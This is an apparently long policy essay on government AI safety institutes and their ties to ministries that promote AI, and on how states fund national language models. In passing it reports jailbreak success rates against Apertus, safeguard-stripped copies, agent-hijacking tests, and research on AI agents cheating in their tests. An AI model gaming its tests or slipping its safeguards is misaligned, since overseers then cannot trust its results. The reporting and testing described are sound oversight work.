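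A government could hire outside experts to test models, and in 2023 the taskforce partly did. DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations concerning weapons and other matters of national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. This is convincing for a test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the examiner has to know which missing details matter. It is much less convincing for tests of biased answers or of a model's ability to copy itself, both of which universities and non-profits already studied. But even for these tests, a department with a single specialist could not have told a good contractor from a bad one.

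Almost everyone agrees that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products, but it is harder to make an outside judge independent. AISI recruited from the companies it examined, and DSIT hoped that developers would also lend it staff. The government had little choice, because expertise in frontier models was scarce outside those companies, but people who expect to return to a company may be reluctant to embarrass it. In a reaction to Sunak's speech published by the Science Media Centre, one expert commentator noted that Sunak objected to companies marking their own homework yet seemed content to let them continue. AISI could add its own assessment of a model, but the developer still decided whether to release it.

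### Access on goodwill

In June, nobody outside the negotiations could tell what "early or priority access" covered. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that the companies had not made clear what data they would share. According to TIME, the negotiators didn't know either, as they had agreed on the wording with the companies before working out the technical details.

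The companies could give testers access to a model in broadly three ways. They could hand over the weights, which would let testers alter the model and study its internal workings. They could place the model on secure government machines, where officials could ask about classified subjects unobserved. Or they could let officials send questions to the model on their own servers, where company staff might watch.

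The government asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, other governments would demand the same, and every extra copy would be another target for thieves. Officials then found that they could run the tests they planned through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. The companies could still watch the tests and perhaps adjust their models to pass, so the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves.

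This was a workable compromise, but it limits what testers can conclude from a reassuring result. If they fail to get dangerous instructions out of a model through a chat window, they learn only that the questions they tried did not work. Someone who stole the weights and fine-tuned the model might succeed. The arrangement on logs also depends on the companies keeping their word.

The record of the first year or so was mixed. Hogarth announced in February 2024 that testing before release had begun. In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the pre-release access it had requested for their latest models. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month, described "real engagement" from leading companies but mentioned only one frontier model that AISI had tested before its release, which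 is consistent with those reports. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later named as one of at least three that AISI had tested before launch. The other two it named, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out after May.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. As far as the published record shows, it tested most of them after their public release. Such tests can still be useful, though they can't prevent harm that a model has already made possible. In April 2024, for example, AISI found that even basic tricks got past the safeguards of publicly available models.

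Relying on the companies' goodwill also affects how the tester behaves. Officials told themselves that they should keep the companies friendly, because antagonising them could lose AISI the access it depended on. The government also wanted these companies to invest in Britain, which gave it another reason for caution. AISI often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. It cited security and intellectual property, which are real concerns, but outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld results for those reasons or to avoid offending the companies. Voluntary testing is also weakest when it is most needed, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse.

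The companies got something in return, which may explain why the arrangement survived. They received advice on weapons risks from people with knowledge they lacked, and they could point to an outside check when politicians proposed regulation. Bracknell News reported that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day, but said it was time to move quickly without laws.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to compel companies to provide models, training data and documentation, and to let AISI and other regulators block a release that looked unsafe. Only the power to compel access follows from Sunak's argument, because a state that must measure a danger needs a right to examine the model. Blocking a release also requires a judgement about how reliable the tests are and how much harm a mistaken ban would do. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government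 planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. In August 2026 ministers were still defending the voluntary system.

### Why the government changed course

Growing alarm about the technology is the best-documented reason for the taskforce's shift to testing. In March, the government's white paper on AI regulation had discussed existential risk only briefly, treating it as high-impact but low-probability. Hundreds of scientists and executives later signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak raised the statement with the three chief executives in May, TIME reported. When he announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). He quoted the statement in his October speech, but added that people needn't lose sleep over the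 risk and that some experts thought such a catastrophe would never happen.

Ministers also saw a role that no other government had taken. In the June speech Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and in October he argued that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. DSIT wrote that the institute would deepen Britain's "stake in this strategically important technology", language much like that of the March security paper. Testing offered a country that could not lead in building models another way to lead in AI, at least for a while. The United States set up its own institute at almost the same time, though with about a tenth of the budget, by TIME's estimate.

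Ministers probably chose Hogarth because his views suited a course they already favoured, rather than adopting that course because he persuaded them. Donelan had named safety and reliability as the priority in April, and Sunak had described the taskforce's £100 million as safety funding six days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment. On his appointment, Hogarth said that AI safety had been under-resourced even as capabilities accelerated, and he then hired people who agreed.

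Cost may partly explain why the taskforce turned from building models to testing them, though there is hardly any direct evidence for this. Ministers did not mention the price of training a model when they appointed Hogarth, renamed the taskforce or launched AISI. The inference is still reasonable, because a few dozen researchers cost far less than a succession of ever larger training runs. But cost can explain only why nobody in government fought to train a model, not why ministers spent the money on testing when they could just as well have spent it on putting existing models into hospitals.

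### Had Britain given up building?

By November, anyone who had hoped in April for a British model could reasonably complain that the government had dropped it. In September, Camrose told Parliament what the £100 million was for. He kept April's promise to help Britain "adopt" safe AI but left out the word "build". In November the staff and money went to the new AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test models. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, praised the institute but hoped for future initiatives on "talent, compute, and investment".

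The government replied that it was building capability by other means. Its launch announcement put the AI Research Resource at £300 million and promised to increase public AI computing capacity thirtyfold. By May 2024, AISI was citing a total of £1.5 billion for compute to support government and academia. Ministers could add that they had never committed to training a model, and that testing and building require some of the same skills. For instance, AISI's engineers built their own software agents around existing models, and these ranked among the top three on a public benchmark for AI assistants.

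The reply is partly right, since the new machines would help anyone who wanted to train a British model later. But training a model takes more than compute, and no organisation had the task and the budget to do it. Britain had not secured the use of anyone else's models either. The access the companies promised in 2023 was for research and safety, so it gave hospitals and ministries no right to use a frontier model in their work.

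## 2023 to 2025: how other countries placed safety institutes beside capability programmes

Ilott and Leung counted ten bodies like AISI by November 2024, and these had formed an international network. Governments that also wanted to build national AI capability had to decide how close the institutes testing AI should be to the officials promoting it. Britain had turned a capability programme into a testing body and left promotion to other officials in the same department. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India took different routes, but also put their institutes under ministries or agencies that were promoting AI.

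### Outgrowth, branch or sibling

Britain's safety institute grew out of its capability body, and India's is part of the national AI mission. In Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea, the institute is separate from the capability programme and run by a different office, agency or university.

| Country | Start | Where the institute sits | Budget | Same minister as the promoter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
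| Britain | 2 November 2023 | Technology department (DSIT); Cabinet Office since 2026 | £100 million at first, as the taskforce | Yes, until 2026 |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | No separate figure | Partly; twelve ministries and agencies take part |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole host centre, from 2022 | The same agency backs both |
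| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Industry department | C$50 million over five years | Yes |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | No separate figure | Yes, the science minister |
| India | Announced 30 January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | No separate figure | Yes, and the same mission |

India's safety institute is the most closely tied to a national capability programme. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 to strengthen the country's position in AI. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, lists the institute under its "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at a press event about a planned Indian model, which the government's digital-services division, NeGD, recorded in *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). Officials also announced more than 18,000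 graphics processors for Indian developers, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, was a senior official in the IT ministry.

The Indian institute has a small centre and relies on "cells" at partner organisations for much of its technical work. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, companies and start-ups to apply to host one. A company that builds a model with the mission's support could therefore also host part of the testing body, unless the detailed rules exclude it. The mandate covers Indian safety tools, benchmarks, guidelines and training, and doesn't mention testing foreign frontier models before release. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the institute exists. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary published a year after Vaishnaw's announcement, lists the institute among new bodies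 that the guidelines recommend setting up, and says the guidelines put "innovation over restraint".

South Korea's institute formally sits alongside the capability programme, but its conflict of interest is easier to see than India's. Its host, ETRI, is a state research institute that works with the science ministry. At the opening, the director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to make sure that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles abroad, and described the institute as a collaborative body rather than a regulator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In August 2025 ETRI began work on a model as a member of one of five teams the ministry had chosen to build national foundation models. If the ministry asked the institute to check whether the five models would help someone make a chemical weapon, the institute's staff would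 be judging a model their employer had helped to train, along with the models of four competitors.

Canada's institute sits inside the industry department, whose minister at the time, François-Philippe Champagne, was also responsible for helping Canadian companies develop and adopt AI. The institute's C$50 million came from a C$2.4 billion AI package, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and made up about 2 per cent of it. But bodies outside the department run much of the research. CIFAR, an independent research organisation, received C$27 million to run a programme in which outside scientists propose the projects. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs a separate stream on questions the government chooses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024),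 a briefing for the minister, assigns policy coordination and international work to an office in the department.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The S$50 million often quoted as the institute's budget comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. This funding started in October 2022, before the designation, and pays for all the centre's research on "trust technologies", according to the centre's *About Us*. These include methods for analysing data without exposing it, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. The university gives the researchers some independence,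 but IMDA helps fund them, works with them on testing and backs Singapore's own language models.

Japan went furthest in spreading responsibility for its safety institute across government. The economy ministry, METI, which also subsidises Japanese model developers, launched the institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) named nine ministries and agencies as the main participants, and by August 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed twelve, plus five related organisations. The participants include the police, the defence ministry and the national security secretariat, so it would be harder for METI alone to suppress an awkward finding.

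The Japan AI Safety Institute's structure slows its work. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains of layered governance and of having to work under several sets of information rules. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, against about 200 at Britain's AISI and about 60 at the American institute. The government has decided to double the Japanese institute's staff. So far the institute has mostly published guides and an open-source evaluation tool and worked on international standards. It still lists its capacity to evaluate frontier models as something to develop.

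Britain's example is a poor guide to the other institutes, because AISI mainly examines models built by others, whereas much of the Canadian, Indian and Japanese work is research or guidance for companies. A minister has less reason to interfere with a guide to testing than with a bad test result for a named product. If these institutes start to publish such results, their place in government will matter more.

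### The British renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI, and more closely with the national security community.

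The release dropped two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with them elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through its work on AI assurance (checking that a system does what its supplier claims). He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from every country, open or closed. He kept loss of control in its remit, citing that year's *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

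Kyle argued that people would adopt AI, and the economy would grow, only if the government dealt with the dangers. In his statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he also said the new name described "the priorities they have always focussed on". The second claim is mostly fair, since weapons and cyber-attacks had been among the institute's concerns from the start. But so had harm to society, and in November 2024 Ilott and Leung still named impacts on society as one of the five things AISI's tests covered. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, describes the change as a broader mandate, which is accurate for crime but not for bias.

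The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle's letter supports only the narrower reading that the two bodies assess whether models' scientific abilities could serve military as well as civilian ends. Testing a model for possible military uses is different from deploying it, although the same experts may well advise on both.

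The press release also announced that the government's new Sovereign AI unit had agreed with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the release that he looked forward to seeing how the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and that Anthropic would keep working with AISI on evaluations. The same minister was therefore seeking Anthropic as a partner for economic growth and overseeing the institute that tested its models for danger.

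### The American renaming of June 2025

The American institute belonged to NIST, the federal standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In 2024 the department based the institute's work on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. On 3 June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

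CAISI kept much of the old institute's work. It stayed in NIST and could still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. The US Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The announcement doesn't list loss of control among these risks, and it uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

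Most of the additions concern competition with other countries. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in adversaries' systems, and track how widely people abroad used foreign AI. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These last two tasks are trade promotion, and seem to have little to do with finding out whether a model is dangerous.

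Lutnick said that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. That was a weak reason for reforming this institute, which had worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate anyone. His statement makes more sense as a signal to companies that the administration wanted them to treat the centre as a source of help.

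Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*).

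A presentation by NIST (2026) the following March has evidence for both views. By then CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers that gave it access to models before and after release and waived the usual terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards. It led a task force on testing whose members included the National Security Agency and the energy department, and it had published research on AI agents that cheat in their tests. A safety institute could have done all of this. But the first focus area that NIST listed for CAISI was to support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and the second was to shape the international environment in favour of American AI. CAISI's mandate combines testing and promotion in one body more explicitly than any of the British or Asian arrangements had.

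The two governments also took opposite approaches to political speech. Britain excluded it from its institute's work. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for research into whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and CAISI later reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

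The international network then also dropped "safety" from its name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. The new name describes work that every member, including CAISI, could still agree to do.

### What is wrong with promoting and testing under one minister

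The objection doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A minister who has spent public money on a national model and promised that it will bring growth suffers politically if a tester finds a serious fault in it. The same minister usually approves the tester's budget, has a say in who runs it and may decide what it publishes. The tester's staff know this and, without being told to, may look less hard for faults in the favoured model or report them more quietly.

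The arrangement makes even an honest tester less credible. If outsiders can't distinguish a good result from a softened one, they have reason to discount all good results, and the government loses much of the value of the testing it funds. They also have reason to doubt bad results for rivals. In its March presentation, NIST included a comparison in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. The comparison may well be accurate, but NIST had asked the same centre to help American AI win customers abroad, so a foreign ministry choosing between Chinese and American models would want someone else to repeat the test.

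The best precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the commission had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry while also licensing reactors and protecting the public from them. Giving it both jobs seemed sensible at the time because it employed most of the people who understood reactors.

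In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission separated its regulatory staff from the officials who developed and promoted reactors. Both groups still answered to the same five commissioners, much as a safety institute and a capability programme may both answer to one minister, and the criticism continued. In the mid-1960s scientists at Brookhaven, one of the commission's laboratories, revised an earlier estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had become much larger, and the new results were worse, but the commission didn't publish them until 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work as it assumed.

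Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and a separate agency took over research and development. The conflict of interest was a main reason for the split. Another was the oil crisis, which made politicians want one agency for research on every kind of energy.

The AEC could decide whether a reactor was built, so its most dangerous possible mistake was a lenient licence. No safety institute can make that mistake, because none can decide whether a model is built. An institute could, however, repeat the AEC's failure with the Brookhaven study, when the commission misused its control of information. Information is nearly all that a safety institute produces, and it could withhold a bad result for a national model without any legal power.

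People who want more reactors have long complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has regulated nuclear power since 1975 with no duty to promote it, has every reason to delay because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. Congress partly agreed in 2024, and told the commission to revise its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. A separate AI tester with power to block releases could face the same complaint, but one that only measures and reports cannot delay releases very much.

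### What closeness is supposed to supply

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that a tester needs people, compute and the companies' trust, all of which are easier to get near a capability programme. People who can find dangerous abilities in a model have usually helped to build models. ETRI's image researchers, for example, work on output quality and safety at the same time. A small country may not have enough such people to staff two organisations. Chips are also easier to share, because a tester needs many for a few weeks before a release and fewer for the rest of the year.

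The argument about trust is that a developer will more readily hand over an unreleased model to an office that also wants its business to succeed. This is plausible but harder to check. Kim's promise to Korean companies and Lutnick's description of CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" were both meant to give firms that reassurance, and CAISI later secured the waivers that let it attack the models freely. But British officials had obtained access to unreleased models before the Sovereign AI unit signed anything with Anthropic, so access evidently did not depend on a deal on growth.

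The evidence that closeness to a capability programme helps a safety institute recruit staff is weaker than the argument suggests. Japan's institute has partnership agreements with five research organisations and a host that belongs to the economy ministry's network, but it had only 30 people. It attributes this to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. The UK's AISI grew to about 200 people after it separated from the work of promoting AI, although it stayed in the same department. A large budget and freedom to hire may explain the difference better than distance from a capability programme.

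The defenders are right that an institute without regulatory power has little to misuse. It can't license a dangerous model as a favour to a minister, and AISI's refusal to declare any model safe should stop a minister from using its tests as a seal of approval. But this protects the public only against false reassurance, not against an institute that finds something alarming and keeps quiet. There is no well-documented case of a government suppressing a result to protect its national model, but so many results are secret that this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

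The conflict is more serious when the institute tests models that its own government backs. Britain had no frontier model of its own in 2025, so a harsh report from AISI would have embarrassed a foreign company and perhaps lost the country an investment. A harsh report on one of Korea's national models would embarrass the ministry that chose the team. The conflict therefore grows as a capability programme succeeds, and a government that expects success has reason to separate the institute from the programme early, while doing so is still easy.

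Full separation is difficult for a country with few specialists, but there are other protections. Parliament could fix the tester's budget for several years and let it publish results without a minister's approval, except where they would help an attacker. Ilott and Leung expected AISI's planned legal footing to give it more "power and independence". Publishing the methods also helps, even where the results are secret. CAISI released the code for its tests of agent hijacking, so anyone who doubts its comparison of American and Chinese models can rerun at least some of those tests. South Korea could make an even easier change by moving its institute out of ETRI, so that the staff would at least not have to test their employer's model.

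## 2023 to 2026: national models and how governments paid for them

South Korea's five national teams were part of a rapid increase in government-backed sovereign AI projects. In January 2023, CNAS could find only one such project outside the United States and China. By mid-2026, version 2.0 of its index listed 184 projects in 67 countries. Governments launched 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the next six months. Most of the projects build infrastructure, such as data centres, and about a third build or adapt models.

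The money is much more concentrated than the projects. According to CNAS, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they are a better measure of ambition than of results.

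Of roughly 63 model projects in the index, 25 name an existing model that they built on. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of those 25, and three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. But more governments are now paying to train models from scratch. CNAS says such models have roughly doubled in number every year and now make up about 40 per cent of model projects, though its own project count gives only a third (21 of 63). The difference may come from projects that combine training from scratch with building on an existing model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez 2026), an essay by one of the index's co-authors, counted four of these in January, and adding them to the 21 gives almost exactly 40 per cent.

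CNAS attributes the rise to fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers. Chavez adds that the supply of good open-weight models may be shrinking anyway. Meta decided its new Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release, and Alibaba has hinted at a more closed approach to its Qwen models.

Governments have paid for national models mainly by running a state laboratory, giving universities time on a public supercomputer, subsidising chips for private companies, or holding a contest.

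### Falcon: a state laboratory

Abu Dhabi's government employed the developers itself. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B in September. The numbers are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the individual values in the weights file. TII trained the larger model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from filtered web pages. It used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once, rented from Amazon, for about 7 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

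Falcon 180B went to the top of Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing such models. By December 2023, Alibaba's Qwen-72B had overtaken it with fewer than half the parameters. TII then turned to much smaller models. The largest in its Falcon 3 series, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters.

A state laboratory can move quickly because one patron decides what to build and pays for all of it. The patron wants a result that the world will notice, such as a high place in a ranking, but a ranking measures a model on only one day. TII didn't need customers to survive, so it could publish a model that few organisations had the chips to run, and it didn't have to find out what ministries or companies in the Emirates would use.

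The Emirates also didn't commit to training from scratch. In September 2025 their AI university, MBZUAI, and the technology group G42 released K2-Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning. Chavez points out that they built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The country had the money and staff to train its own base model but chose a Chinese one for a flagship project, presumably because it was better than any Emirati model.

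### Apertus: a university consortium

Switzerland subsidised its national model, Apertus, mostly by giving researchers time on a computer that the country already owned. The two federal universities of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant from the centre, and USI's *Apertus*, a page from the university in Lugano, says the Swiss Confederation funded the project.

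The consortium released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Training the larger model took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The training ran on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 of that type.

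The Apertus team shared Alps with weather forecasters, physicists and other users, which caused problems that a company with its own data centre wouldn't have. When the team checked websites for permission to use their text, it sent so many requests that they looked like a cyber-attack to internet providers. During work on the next version, a provider blacklisted an address that all the centre's scientists shared. For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, so the team could train Apertus only at night and at weekends.

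That next version was Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the consortium continued training the existing models instead of starting again. The main training stages took roughly 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the project. The rest went on work such as tests, abandoned variants and later fine-tuning. A government that budgeted only for the successful run would have had less than a quarter of the chip-hours it needed. The team also stopped training the 70-billion-parameter model before it had processed all of its image and audio data, and that model does worse than the smaller one on several image tests.

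Grants to universities reward openness and teaching. The consortium published the model's weights, training data and code so that another country could repeat the work. It used only openly available data and removed material from websites whose owners had opted out, including text collected before they opted out. Commercial developers are often less careful about this, which gives them more data to train on.

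Xu and colleagues compared the base version of Apertus 1.5 70B, before fine-tuning, with Qwen3.5 27B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Average score on tests of | Apertus 1.5 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in many languages | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 47.3 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 58.3 | 82.8 |

The Apertus team ran these tests itself and had no reason to make its own model look bad. Qwen3.5 27B isn't a frontier model, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows. The consortium doesn't dispute this. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the aim is trustworthy AI that others can build on, and that Apertus isn't competing with companies' frontier models.

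Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so Xu and colleagues also tested copies with the refusals stripped out, to see how much they would help someone planning an attack. In the ordinary released version of the small model, 31.5 per cent of human-written attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded. They conclude that the main protection against misuse is that the models aren't very capable, which is one advantage of being behind the frontier. A national programme that caught up would lose that protection, and the people running it would have to think much harder about publishing the weights.

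### What Ticino got from a small model

The Canton of Ticino's translation tool is the best evidence that a model well below the frontier can be useful. Ticino is an Italian-speaking canton in Switzerland, which has four national languages, and its officials translate a lot of documents that they can't send to an outside service. The migration office benefits most, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, because it handles personal papers in several languages.

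The company Artificialy built the tool on the smaller Apertus model. It fine-tuned the model on human-translated texts and improved it further with human feedback. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the scores from the company's own tests.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Meta's Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B, before fine-tuning | 92% |
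| Apertus 8B, after fine-tuning | 94% |

The small Swiss model started slightly behind Meta's Llama Scout and moved ahead only after fine-tuning. The company apparently didn't fine-tune Scout on the same texts, though doing so might well have improved it too. The tests therefore show that a small model with the right extra training is good enough for this job, but not that Switzerland had to train it from scratch.

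Confidentiality doesn't require that either, since Ticino could have run Llama on its own machines. Model size matters more. A model in the usual format needs about two bytes of memory per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good chip. A model with 750 billion parameters would need around 1,500 gigabytes, and few cantons would buy the hardware for that.

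The argument for Apertus is that Swiss institutions can train a successor, and say exactly what data went into it, whatever Meta does with Llama. The value of this depends on whether foreign developers keep releasing open-weight models. If they do, the need for translation alone will not have justified paying for Apertus.

### Subsidised chips for private companies

Japan and India mostly helped others pay for compute instead of building models themselves. Japan's economy ministry, METI, launched its Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC, in February 2024. It subsidises rented chips for projects that last about half a year, then invites new applicants. The first seven recipients, which included start-ups and the University of Tokyo, shared up to 8.4 billion yen, worth about $57 million at the time. GENIAC supported ten projects in its first cycle, 20 in the second and 24 in the third.

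GENIAC allowed different methods. Stockmark and Preferred Elements each trained a model of about 100 billion parameters from scratch, while ABEJA continued training a model from France's Mistral on Japanese text. Preferred Elements' parent company said the model beat GPT-4 on Jaster, a set of Japanese-language tests. But a developer that chooses its own test can usually find one its model does well on, and GPT-4 was already more than a year old. Still, Japanese companies had hardly any models of this size before the programme, and METI got several for a fraction of the cost of one frontier model.

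India made a similar offer on a larger scale. The IndiaAI Mission, which also runs the country's safety institute, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, or about $1.25 billion. It arranges for private data centres to rent out chips and pays up to 40 per cent of the price for approved users. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first company to build an Indian foundation model under the mission. Sarvam got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of about 99 crore rupees, or roughly $11 million. Running them all without a break would give about 18 million chip-hours, more than twice the number used to train Falcon 180B, and on faster chips.

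A month later, Sarvam released a 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from one of Mistral's. Critics asked why the country's chosen company was presenting an adapted French model. It wasn't the model the mission had commissioned, but the complaint shows how much government backing raises expectations. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch. India also showed Param2, from the university-led BharatGen project.

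Under this method, the government doesn't have to know which design will work. A company that pays 60 per cent of the bill has good reason not to waste chips, and it will probably choose a product it can sell. The subsidy favours companies that already have some money and a plan. A rich company may take the subsidy for a model it would have trained anyway, in which case the public money buys nothing extra.

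A ministry can also divide its help among too many teams. A ministry with 4,800 chips for six months can give them all to one team or give 200 each to 24 teams. The 24 teams will produce more variety, more trained engineers and perhaps some useful specialised models, but none of them can train anything close to the frontier. Japan chose many teams, while India concentrated most of its early help on Sarvam. Either choice is defensible if the ministry doesn't promise frontier models from a programme that gives each team a few hundred chips.

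### South Korea's contest

South Korea tried to combine competition with a single national goal. In June 2025 the science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project to develop models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. The ministry would test their models every few months, drop the weakest and give the remaining teams more support, including the use of government-owned chips.

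The deadlines made the teams build quickly. SK Telecom's A.X K1 came out in December 2025 with 519 billion parameters, and its successor, A.X K2, had 688 billion by the summer, An and Seo (2026), in *LG, SKT and Upstage clear second hurdle for "national team" AI*, report. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 reached 750 billion. These figures make Apertus look tiny, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. A common rule of thumb for the calculations in a training run is

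calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A.X K1 is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters per token, while Falcon and Apertus use all of theirs.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
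| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 (2025) | 519 billion | 33 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

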